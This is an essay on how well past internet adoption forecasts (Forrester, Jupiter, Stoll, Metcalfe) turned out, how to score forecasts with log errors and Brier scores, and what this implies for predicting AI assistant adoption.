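# What past internet forecasts teach about predicting AI adoption

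## What adoption forecasts claim and why the internet is the comparison

An adoption forecast is a prediction of how widely a new technology will spread by a given date, and often of what it will displace. Research firms sell these forecasts to companies, executives offer them in interviews, and journalists repeat them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer requests in ordinary language, have prompted a new round of them. On February 19, 2024, the technology advisory firm Gartner predicted that traditional search engine volume would drop 25% by 2026 as people took their questions to chatbots (Gartner, 2024).

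Twenty-five years earlier, another research firm made a similar prediction about the internet. According to Forrester's 1999 press release, *Online Advertising To Reach $33 Billion Worldwide By 2004*, newspapers and direct mail stood to lose as much as 18% of their expected 2004 revenue as advertisers moved money to the web. Both predictions include a newcomer, an established business, a percentage and a year. Because 2004 has passed, anyone can check what happened to the businesses the internet threatened, see whether the forecasters mostly erred in one direction, and ask whether people forecasting AI are likely to make the same mistakes.

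### Four things that one forecast can mean

Even a precise-looking number is easy to misread. E-Commerce Times reported that Forrester's study predicted an 18% decrease in newspaper revenues, but Forrester's press release described an 18% reduction from *expected* revenue. Suppose publishers expected their revenue to grow by a quarter between 1999 and 2004. Taking 18% off that higher figure would leave them with about 2.5% more revenue than in 1999, not 18% less.

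A larger confusion comes from treating four quantities as one. *Adoption* is the share of a population that uses a technology at all within a stated period. *Intensity of use* is how often, how long or for how many tasks adopters use it. *Substitution* is the part of that use that replaces use of something older rather than adding to it. The fourth quantity is the income of the *incumbent*, the established product or organisation that forecasters see as under threat. Readers of a headline about one of these tend to assume that the other three moved with it, but the four don't necessarily move together.

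In a hypothetical town, 1,000 adults together make 100,000 searches a month on one search engine. A fifth of the searches are for shopping. The search engine earns ten cents in advertising on each of those and nothing on the rest, so it takes in $2,000 a month. An AI assistant then becomes available. In its first year, 100 people use it, each making four requests a month. In its second year, 600 people use it, each making five requests a month. Three-quarters of the requests are for things nobody would have typed into a search engine, such as a letter to the landlord. The rest replace searches, one in ten of which would have been for shopping.

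| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 10% of adults | 60% of adults |
| Intensity of use, per adopter | 4 requests a month | 5 requests a month |
| Substitution | 100 searches lost (0.1%) | 750 searches lost (0.75%) |
| Search engine's monthly income | $1,999 | $1,992.50 |

The local paper could truthfully report that the number of users had grown sixfold in a year and that most of the town now used the assistant, but the search engine's owner would have trouble finding the effect in the accounts. The result depends heavily on how often each adopter uses the assistant. If each made 100 requests a month, the search engine would lose 15% of its searches at the same 60% adoption.

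In the mid-1990s, internet use grew quickly but seemed to change people's habits little. Pew Research Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995) reported that the number of Americans going online had more than doubled in a year. Yet few of them considered it essential, and e-mail was the only feature they used regularly. They had not begun to buy things online, and there was little indication that they had changed how they followed the news.

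Researchers who study AI now often measure adoption and intensity of use separately. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses home browsing records to find when a household first took up ChatGPT, and measures intensity as the seconds spent on the site. Its adoption measure doesn't require continued use, which is sensible because people may switch to a phone app that the browsing records miss, but a household that tried ChatGPT and lost interest can still count as an adopter. The gap between the two measures is wide at work. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 62% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in May 2026, but that it was used by at least half of the people doing the task in under 3% of job tasks.

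Income does not always move least. In August 1999, Internet News' *Online Ad Spending Predicted to Reach $11.5B by 2003* reported that the research firm Jupiter Communications expected online classifieds to grow from 1% of the classified advertising market in 1998 to 6.4% by 2003. Jupiter expected newspapers and other established sellers of classifieds to lose $3.2 billion, or 13%, according to Carlson (1999), *Nibbling on Newspapers' Bread and Butter*. The expected loss is about twice the online share because online ads were cheaper. Forrester argued that a newspaper classified cost many times more than an online job listing, so most of the money was lost when an ad moved online. Cheap online ads also pushed down what everyone else could charge.

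Advertising spending can also lag behind changes in consumer behaviour. *Newspaper Ad Spending on the Rise* (Cox, 1999) reports that US newspaper advertising grew 6.3% in 1998, to $43.9 billion, while online advertising approached $2 billion. Forrester's explanation in 2003, as reported in The Media Leader's *Internet Brings Huge Changes In Traditional Media Consumption*, was that consumers change their habits well before businesses change their budgets. A publisher who looked only at the accounts in those years would have felt safer than readers' behaviour warranted.

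### Bias, calibration and horizon

*Bias* is a tendency to err in the same direction, either too high or too low. A forecaster who is 20% too high half the time and 20% too low the other half is inaccurate but unbiased. One who is always 20% too high is biased, which is in a way better, because a reader who knows about the bias can correct for it.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right. If a well-calibrated analyst makes ten forecasts with 80% confidence in each, about eight should come true. If only four do, she was overconfident. With so few forecasts, though, even a perfectly calibrated analyst would get exactly eight right only 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time by chance. Six correct forecasts are therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, while five or fewer, which has a 3% chance, starts to be strong evidence.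 These figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, which would not be true of ten internet forecasts from the same boom year.

An analyst can be overconfident without being biased. If she gives ten ranges at 80% confidence and four outcomes land outside them, two above and two below, her ranges were probably too narrow. If all four land below, she was probably too optimistic as well. Neither Gartner nor Forrester attached a probability to the percentages in their press releases, so a reader can measure how far off the forecasts were but cannot say much about the firms' calibration.

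A forecast's *horizon* is the time between making it and the date it is about. Forrester's was five years. Gartner's was either under two years or nearly three, depending on whether "by 2026" means the start or the end of that year. Horizon matters because the same number can be far too high for one date and too low for another. Online sales made up 0.6% of US retail sales in the last quarter of 1999 and 1.8% in the third quarter of 2003, according to *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a Census Bureau series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 17.1%, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). A 1999 forecast of 10% would have been far too high for 2003 and too low for 2026.

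### Why the internet

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. Choosing it takes judgement, and a different choice can give a different answer. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* recounts commentators' predictions about the printing press, radio and television, and someone could reasonably compare AI with one of those instead of the internet.

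The internet is a useful comparison mostly for practical reasons. Elon University's *About Imagining the Internet* describes a collection that includes more than 4,000 predictions about it from the early 1990s. Pollsters and government statisticians then measured what happened year after year, though their surveys are not perfectly comparable. Pew, for example, moved from telephone polls to web and mail questionnaires in 2023. The internet also put pressure on many of the organisations that AI assistants now compete with, including newspapers and encyclopedias.

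The internet is still one technology, and the best figures come from one country. The predictions that survive were made by people who spoke up, largely technologists and pundits. Many also had something to sell. The Pew excerpt notes that prophets of new technology often hope to profit, and Gartner used its search forecast to promote a marketing conference. A firm that sells advice has some reason to publish a dramatic number, though that alone does not make the number wrong.

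### The internet's transitions in order

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989, and 14% of American adults were online by 1995, according to Pew surveys reported by Connecticut Public (2014). The Census Bureau found internet access in 18.0% of US households in 1997, 26.2% in 1998 and 41.5% in 2000. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) reports that 52% of adults used the internet in 2000 and 97% do now. Home broadband spread later. Only 1% of adults had it in March 2000, and the share did not pass half until September 2007.

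Online shopping started early and grew slowly. Amazon opened as an online bookstore in July 1995, according to Quartz. Eight years later, 61% of American adults used the internet, but less than 2% of retail spending was online. The share is still climbing, and PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts it at nearly 18% for the third quarter of 2026.

News moved online over the same years. In 1995, 4% of Americans went online for news at least once a week. A few years later the share was between 15% and 26%, depending on the Pew survey, according to CBS News. The web was also becoming the normal way to be online. By October 1996, 73% of online users had tried it, up from 21% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. Reference works followed, with Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia, opening in 2001.

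Forecasters predicted the effects of digital books years before Amazon released its Kindle reader in late 2007. In 2000, Forrester forecast how much money the music and book industries would lose to digital copying and distribution. By the summer of 2008, the Kindle was familiar enough for Washington Post journalists to ask Microsoft's chief executive whether everyone would own one in ten years, in an exchange that appears in Gizmodo's *Ballmer Predicts Death of Printed Media*.

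Mobile came last and spread fastest. Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007, according to PYMNTS's *Study Finds Americans Make AI a Daily Habit at Record Speed*. The share of American adults who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in May 2011 to 51% in January 2013, and it is 91% today, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026).

### How far AI assistants resemble the internet

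The early users of generative AI resemble those of the internet. David Deming, a Harvard economist who surveyed AI use in 2024, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024) that younger and better-educated people take up almost every new technology first, including generative AI. In 2000, 70% of Americans under 30 used the internet, compared with 14% of those over 64. Deming also thought that generative AI did not yet have a "killer app", the one use that makes everybody want a technology. Americans in 1995 were similarly going online in large numbers without quite knowing what for.

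The differences between the internet and AI mostly make AI adoption faster. An American who wanted the internet in 1997 needed a computer, a phone line and a subscription. Deming guesses that AI spread quickly because people already had computers and connections, so a newcomer only had to open a web page. The Decoder cautioned that direct comparison is difficult because personal computers and the internet cost more and needed more infrastructure. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* observes that technologies in general have also spread faster over time. Projections of AI adoption based on the internet's early pace are therefore likely to be too low.

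The main AI assistants have free versions, so people can try one without committing to anything, whereas a family that had bought a computer and paid a monthly internet bill had good reason to use the connection. The same adoption figure therefore probably implies less use for AI, at least at first. Improvements to the assistants might offset this. Internet service improved too, but moving from dial-up to broadband required new equipment and new lines, and broadband took most of a decade to reach half of American adults. An AI company can give all its users a better model overnight. A forecast based on today's assistants will go out of date quickly, and people who tried an early version and gave up may come back.

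### What counts as an information institution

An *information institution* is an organisation or service that people rely on to find, check or learn things, such as a newspaper, library, university, encyclopedia or search engine. Shops are not information institutions, but online shopping is worth studying because its figures form a long, regular series.

These institutions rarely support themselves by selling information alone. Universities sell degrees as well as teaching, and public libraries depend on budgets that officials set. By Carlson's account, classified advertising brought in about a third of revenue at the larger American newspapers in 1999, so a paper could keep a reader and still lose the advertising money. Carlson's example was Ralph Lowenstein, a 69-year-old former journalism dean who read at least two newspapers a day but researched his new car on the web and bought it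 without looking at any classified ads.

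## How to score an old forecast

To find out whether internet forecasts were mostly too high or too low, a grader needs forecasts that nobody picked because of how they turned out. The grader keeps the ones with a date and a measurable quantity, then decides which statistics will count as the outcome before looking at them. Next, the grader calculates the errors and compares them across time horizons and types of forecast. The arithmetic is easy, so graders disagree mostly because of the earlier choices, which can make the same record look mostly right or mostly wrong.

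### Collecting the forecasts

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is the obvious place to start looking for old internet forecasts. It holds more than 4,200 statements from about 1,000 people. In 2003, Elon professor Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates searched early-1990s media for statements about the future of computer networks. According to the university, the team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" and eight months searching for those names in books, newspaper databases and search engines. They also recorded predictions by anyone else they came across. They included only statements clearly dated between January 1990 and December 1995, according to Elon's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*.

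The collection has gaps that matter for scoring. It started from 200 prominent names, which favours people whom journalists already quoted. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, are slightly overrepresented because both wrote whole books of predictions. Most of the statements also passed through a reporter or an editor, who may have changed them. The 1995 cut-off excludes everything that research firms such as Forrester and Jupiter sold during the boom. The team recorded who spoke, when, where and on what topic, but not the predicted year or amount. They did not mark the statements right or wrong, because they thought it too soon to judge most of them.

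The 4,200 entries are not all separate forecasts, since at least two come from a single Newsweek column by astronomer Clifford Stoll and at least two from a single InfoWorld column by network engineer Bob Metcalfe. One of the Stoll entries, a passage about chat lines, live concerts and cybersex, is filed under "Shopping". The dates seem to be accurate only to the month. Both columns are dated the first, though Stoll's appeared on February 27 and Metcalfe's on December 4. A random sample would give a decent picture of what people were talking about, but a grader would need to check the original texts before scoring anything.

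### Why lists of famous failures mislead

The two columns also appear regularly in popular lists of predictions that turned out badly. In his 1995 column, headlined "The Internet? Bah!", Stoll wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" (reproduced in context by Elon University). He was equally doubtful that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, adding "Uh, sure" (Poynter, 2015), but Amazon opened in July 1995.

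Stoll takes up two of the 25 places on a list by Quartz, whose writer says he declared that the internet would fail. The passages that Elon University preserves contain no such forecast. Stoll was complaining about hype, and much of what he wrote was a matter of taste, such as his remark that a chat line was "a limp substitute for meeting friends over coffee". His line about newspapers is a forecast, but it has no date, and its score depends on whether "replace" means that most readers have moved or that the last printing press has stopped. He did make at least one dated prediction. In 1995 he wrote that in twenty years the country would be full of computer-literate people who had lost touch with what mattered in society, a passage that appears in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*. The twenty years ended in 2015, but nobody can measure whether he was right.

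None of this makes Stoll right, and he answered his critics in 2010 with "Wrong? Yep." In the same reply, which a reader quoted in the Boing Boing forum thread *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later*, he explained that he had been arguing against commentators who thought the internet would solve everybody's problems. Still, a grader who followed the rules would leave most of his column out of the sample.

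Metcalfe, who developed the Ethernet networking technology, made a prediction that is much easier to score. He wrote that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University's copy of the text. He argued that the internet's protocols coped badly with overload and that flat-rate pricing could not pay for the capacity needed for further growth.

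The internet did not collapse in 1996. Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, told a mailing list of network operators that he had eaten, in front of about 1,000 people, the InfoWorld column in which he predicted it would. He conceded because the year had passed without a "gigalapse", his word for a single outage in which users lose a billion hours. In the largest outage he knew of, at AOL in August, users lost 118 million. However, the prediction in his column contained no such threshold. Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, objected that the internet is a collection of separate providers, any of which might have serious trouble without the whole internet collapsing.

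Just before making his own prediction, Metcalfe wrote that almost all the other predictions about 1996 depended on the internet's continuing exponential growth. Those forecasters were right about the growth, and few people quote them now. Someone who knew only Stoll and Metcalfe would conclude that the forecasters of 1995 were too timid, though by Metcalfe's own account he was the exception. A list of forecasts chosen by outcome can't show how often forecasters were wrong or in which direction, because it leaves out the forecasts that weren't laughably wrong.

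Explanations drawn from such lists have the same weakness. The Quartz writer concludes that the successful forecasters understood the technology well enough to reason from first principles, while the unsuccessful ones extrapolated from its limits at the time. But Metcalfe understood network technology as well as almost anyone, and his reasoning from its engineering led him to predict that the internet would collapse. Testing the explanation would require knowing how many other experts reasoned the same way and were wrong.

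A warning can also turn out wrong because people act on it. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it is accurate. Metcalfe had been pressing internet providers to cooperate more, so he could have claimed credit for preventing the collapse he had predicted, but he said instead that "we were lucky".

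### Deciding which forecasts to keep

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the most explicit procedure. The researchers collected as many forecasts as they could, 769 in all, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They kept a forecast only if it had a clear time frame of at least ten years, a due date that had passed, an identifiable method and reasonably specific wording, which excluded just eight. They could establish what had happened for only 435 of the remaining 761. For the others, they ran out of time or could not find data they trusted.

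Forecasts vary in how specific their wording is. In about two-fifths of the 435 cases, the researchers needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" by some date between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that this could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

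Graders sometimes rewrite a vague forecast so that they can score it. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, replaced statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available by 2020" with "X will be available by 2020". The second version is easy to mark, but the forecaster never made that claim. With internet forecasts, it is safer to keep only those that already name a year, a population and a number, and to accept a smaller sample.

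### Fixing the outcome before looking

Suppose someone had predicted in 1995 that half of Americans would be online in 2000. Pew's surveys found that 52% of adults used the internet that year, so by that measure the forecast was slightly too low. The Census Bureau found that 41.5% of households had access, which would make the forecast about a fifth too high. Both sources are reputable, so a grader who looks at both before choosing one can make the forecaster look too optimistic or too pessimistic. Graders can avoid this by writing down beforehand whose figures will count, which population they cover and which month "in 2000" refers to.

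Mullins's team publicly registered its plan in advance, though it later made slight changes to the documents. It looked for two independent sources for each outcome but relied on one for 67 of the 435 forecasts, usually because a single agency was the authority on the subject. Several forecasts were hard to score because they concerned gross national product, which fell out of use in the 1990s, or countries that no longer exist. Internet forecasts pose a similar but milder problem, since a "computer user" or "online household" of 1995 doesn't match any category that surveyors use today.

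### Measuring the error

For forecasts of a quantity, the useful measure is the *signed log error*, the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome:

signed log error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

For example, we can score Metcalfe's gigalapse forecast if we treat his threshold as the size of the outage he expected. He forecast 1,000 million lost user-hours and the actual figure was 118 million, so the error is ln(1,000 ÷ 118), or about +2.14. Raising *e* to that power shows that the forecast was about 8.5 times the actual figure. Because the threshold was a minimum, the true error is at least that large.

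Taking the logarithm treats high and low errors alike. A forecast of double the outcome is 100% too high and a forecast of half the outcome is 50% too low, so averaging percentages makes a balanced forecaster look optimistic. The log errors are +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. The average log error therefore measures bias, and the average of the absolute log errors measures how far off the forecaster usually was.

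Log error works badly when a share is close to 100%. If a forecaster expects 98% of adults to be online and the outcome is 97%, the log error is only +0.01. If the same forecast is stated as 2% of adults offline, and the outcome is 3%, the log error is −0.41. For a technology that nearly everyone uses, the grader has to decide in advance whether to score the share of users or the share of non-users.

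For forecasts of an event, the natural measure is the *timing error* in years:

timing error = year it happened − year forecast

In both measures, a positive number means that the event came later than the forecaster expected, so the forecaster was too optimistic about how fast things would move. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil recalled having forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, for a timing error of −1. Quartz gives the deadline as 2000, which would make the error −3. Both accounts are secondhand, so settling the date would require checking the book itself. Some graders would count no error at all, because an event that arrives early still meets a "by" deadline.

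A forecast of an event that never happens has no timing error, because there is no actual date to compare it with. Mullins's statistical analysis has timing errors for only 236 of its 423 forecasts, so its conclusion that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be early or late applies only to things that eventually happened. Many of the other 187 are presumably forecasts of things that came very late or not at all. If so, the full set leaned towards optimism.

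The log error that a given timing error produces depends on how fast use is growing. If use is doubling every year, as internet use among Americans was in 1995, a forecast with the right shape that runs a year early has a log error of +0.69. If use is growing 5% a year, a one-year slip produces a log error of only about +0.05. A large log error during a boom may therefore mean only that the forecast's timing was slightly off.

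For yes-or-no forecasts with a stated probability, the standard measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score, so someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 by forecasting 70% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

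Hardly any internet forecasters in the 1990s gave probabilities, so this example uses an older forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that about 45 had come true. At 90% confidence, 45 correct forecasts score 0.01 each and 55 wrong ones score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.45.

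That is far worse than giving 50% to everything, but Kahn and Wiener's phrase is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered the milder reading that they thought most items had a "great likelihood", which might mean as little as 65%. He preferred the harsher reading because the book goes on to list "less likely" items with odds as high as 83%. Even at 65%, the average Brier score is 0.29, still worse than giving 50% to everything.

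### What researchers found when they scored technology forecasts

Albright had eight experts rate each of the 100 forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. The forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and pervasive use of computers in business scored very well, while the forecast of human hibernation scored poorly. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

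Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, and forecasts over shorter horizons were more accurate than those over longer ones. Experts made the highest number of forecasts that came true at some point, so Fye and colleagues suggested that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better at predicting when.

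Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 judgements in all. Forecasts about information, such as sensing and command systems, averaged 0.87, while forecasts about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. This agrees with Albright's finding about computers.

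| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | Panel's average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with short and long horizons | Event came within 30% of the horizon either side of the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 with horizons of ten years or more, many not about technology | Same rule, or the forecaster's own range | About 35% |
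| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s, for 2020 | Someone had tested, sold or tried out such a system by 2020 | 76% on average |

Much of the gap between the 14% and 76% hit rates for long-range forecasts comes from the scoring rules. Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast for 2000 is a hit only if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so one that arrived twenty years early still counted. The sample also matters, even under the same rule. Mullins, a co-author of Fye's earlier study, found roughly the same hit rate at ten years, eleven to twenty years and beyond, where that study had found a steep drop. The 30% rule is also looser at long range, since it allows nine years either way on a thirty-year forecast.

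Expert opinion did poorly in Mullins's study, with 10 hits in 61 forecasts, compared with 38 in 80 for forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends. According to the summary, every method beat an uninformed guess, which the researchers estimated would be right 21% of the time. But they tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. The experts scored below 21%, though not by a statistically significant margin. All but one of their 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 document, so the result may reflect that panel more than experts in general.

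The good record of computer forecasts is a poor reason to trust internet forecasts. Albright suggested that this record came from long trends in computing power and cost that were already visible in 1967. Those trends help predict what engineers will be able to build, but how many people will use it, and what they will stop using, is a different question. Kott and Perconti deliberately left adoption out because it depends on markets as well as technology. The best evidence on this point is old. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions of the technical changes themselves. In Mullins's sample, forecasts about the economy had the lowest hit rate of any subject, at 18%. Forecasts that the web would take a given share of newspaper revenue look more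 like these economic forecasts than like the computer forecasts Albright assessed.

Anyone scoring old internet forecasts should at least separate claims about adoption from claims about substitution and income, and short-term forecasts from long-term ones. Dividing the few dozen surviving forecasts any further leaves groups of three or four, in which one bad guess can skew the average. Several forecasts from the same firm in the same year should probably count as one.

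All these studies score only the predictions that forecasters made, and grouping the predictions differently can't fix this limit. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that no forecaster in their sample loses points for a technology that arrived without anyone forecasting it.

### How much depends on the grader

Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, from a book he wrote in the 1990s. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, and reported a success rate of 86%. He marked three as wrong.

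An outside grader checked the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one article had cited in support of the 86%, and found 7% accurate. That list is not identical to the 147 predictions, so some of the gap may come from the selection, but most of it probably comes from how the two men interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He scored this as correct by counting music players, cameras and phones as portable computers, but somebody who had laptops in mind would score it as wrong. He had also predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted devices in shirt pockets and iPods clipped to sleeves. He scored a prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct because some existed, including ones that army units used and others on sale to consumers in Japan.

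Kurzweil reasonably complains that critics pick out his misses and ignore the rest. He objected to one who listed three of his predictions as accurate and five as false and left out nearly all the others. But a forecaster who grades himself can choose an interpretation that makes him right. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant that ordinary objects would contain tiny processors, he was right, but they already did in 2005.

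Even careful outsiders get different accuracy figures from the same marks, depending on how they count them. Kott and Perconti's 76% is an average that includes partial credit. Of the forecasts they cover, 73% were more than half true, 81% were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a direction of research still worth pursuing. Their assessors worked for the army whose research the forecasts were meant to guide, which is a reason to prefer the lower figures.

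Graders who apply a similar rule to the same list can agree quite well. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's low score for Kahn and Wiener, since he and his colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67%. He regraded the 100 predictions himself, as strictly as he could, and found that 49 had clearly come true by 2000. He thought another 25 were close, and counting those would have raised the score to 74%.

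## Forecasts of online shopping and internet growth, scored

American online retail is the easiest case to score by these rules. Forrester and Jupiter Communications forecast it repeatedly, nearly always as a dollar total for a named year, and the Census Bureau has measured it every quarter since the end of 1999. In the table below, outcomes from 2000 onwards are sums of four quarters from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, using Census figures as of November 2026. The quarterly series starts too late for 1998, so that year's outcome is the Census Bureau's first annual figure, $5.0 billion, or 0.2% of all retail sales. The last column gives the signed log error, which is positive when the forecast was too high.

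| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target year | Forecast ($bn) | Outcome ($bn) | Signed log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 1995 | 1998 | 2.3 | 5.0 | −0.78 |
| Jupiter | 1995 | 1998 | 3.1 | 5.0 | −0.48 |
| Forrester | 1997 | 2000 | 7.2 | 27.2 | −1.33 |
| Jupiter | 1997 | 2000 | 15.6 | 27.2 | −0.55 |
| Forrester | 1999 | 2004 | 184 | 70.3 | +0.96 |
| Jupiter | August 2000 | 2003 | 86.3 | 55.7 | +0.44 |
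| Forrester | August 2000 | 2003 | 143.8 | 55.7 | +0.95 |
| Forrester | Later in 2000 | 2005 | 269 | 88.8 | +1.11 |
| Jupiter | January 2004 | 2008 | 117 | 138.1 | −0.17 |
| Forrester | October 2006 | 2011 | 271.1 | 196.4 | +0.32 |
| Forrester | January 2008 | 2012 | 334.7 | 227.5 | +0.39 |
| Forrester | March 2010 | 2014 | 249 | 291.9 | −0.16 |
| Forrester | April 2015 | 2019 | 480 | 554.0 | −0.14 |

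The first eight errors average +0.04, close to zero, because the first four forecasts were much too low and the next four were much too high, so their errors nearly cancel out. The typical miss was a factor of 2.3. No fixed correction would have helped, because one large enough to fix the 1997 forecasts would have made the 2000 forecasts even worse.

### Low in 1997, high by 2000

In 1997 Forrester expected Americans to spend $7.2 billion online in 2000, and Jupiter expected $15.6 billion. In August 2000, CNN's *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000) quoted both firms on what they had missed. Christopher Kelley of Forrester said that more shoppers had attracted more retailers, whose wider choice of goods attracted still more shoppers, and that computers and internet access had become far cheaper than anyone had expected. Vipul Patel of Jupiter gave more weight to marketing. He thought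 heavy spending by companies such as America Online to get people onto the internet had produced "an almost artificial jump" in consumer behaviour.

The two explanations imply different futures. A spiral has no obvious end, but a marketing campaign stops when the money runs out, and Patel warned that this might be about to happen. Accordingly, Forrester forecast sales of $143.8 billion for 2003, while Jupiter forecast $86.3 billion. Actual sales were $55.7 billion, so Patel's forecast was closer but still 55% too high.

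Forrester had already made bolder forecasts of the same kind. It published *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* in 1999. Late in 2000, after a year in which, by the firm's own description, online retailers had been "dropping like flies", Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* raised the estimate for 2000 by 16% and forecast $269 billion for 2005. That included $23 billion from interactive television and mobile devices. The remaining $246 billion is still 2.8 times the Census figure.

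Jupiter came closer than Forrester for every target year in the table that both firms forecast. Jupiter's forecasts also swung less, but Patel's description of his firm's approach as "relatively sober, conservative" doesn't quite fit the early ones, because Jupiter's numbers were higher than Forrester's in 1995 and 1997.

The 1995 rows deserve less weight than the others because they were selected for being wrong. Elon University took both from a 1999 magazine article by Evan Schwartz about the five worst predictions of the internet age. The same article included another miss, Forrester's 1995 forecast of 34.9 million internet users worldwide by 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *Internet sales to reach new heights* estimated 90 million late that year, so the forecast's log error was −0.95.

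A forecast from outside Schwartz's list was much more accurate. In a 1994 book, the internet marketer Bill Eager wrote that online shopping had "the potential to increase to $4.8 billion annually by 1998", according to Elon University. That is within 5% of the Census count. Eager described only a potential, so he would not get full credit under strict scoring, but his figure shows that not all mid-1990s forecasts were far too low.

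### What counts as an online sale

Schwartz wrote that sales in 1998 had turned out to be more than $13 billion, rather than using the Census count. His figure matches one in ClickZ's *Internet Retailing Expected to Hit $13 Billion in Revenue*. The Boston Consulting Group had polled 127 online retailers for Shop.org, the retailers' trade association, found revenue of $4.4 billion in the first half of 1998, and projected the rest of the year. If that was Schwartz's source, his "real number" was itself a forecast, and it covered North America rather than the United States. The Boston Consulting Group later put the full year at $14.9 billion, according to ClickZ's *Online Retailing to Reach $36 Billion in 1999*.

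Other estimates of the same year were lower. InternetNews' *500 Percent E-Commerce Growth Predicted* (1999) gives $8 billion. Forrester had projected $7.8 billion, counting travel but not cars, according to InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. Computerworld contrasted the Shop.org figure with that of the research firm eMarketer, which expected $4.5 billion worldwide.

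Jupiter's 1995 forecast of $3.1 billion scores −0.48 against the Census count, −0.95 against $8 billion and −1.43 against $13 billion. It was too low by all three measures, but the shortfall ranges from a little over a third to three-quarters, depending on the measure. Eager's near-perfect score would fall to −1.00 against Schwartz's figure.

The scores for the boom-year forecasts depend mainly on whether travel counts as retail. The Census series leaves out travel bookings. Forrester usually included them, though it didn't specify this in its 1999 press release. Its later counts were $141.4 billion with travel and $89.0 billion without for 2004, and $176.4 billion with travel and $113.6 billion without for 2005. Even the counts without travel are well above the Census figures, perhaps because they include sales such as event tickets and auctions.

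| Outcome used | Error of the 1999 forecast ($184bn for 2004) | Error of the 2000 forecast ($269bn for 2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Census series | +0.96 | +1.11 |
| Forrester's count without travel | +0.73 | +0.86 |
| Forrester's count with travel | +0.26 | +0.42 |

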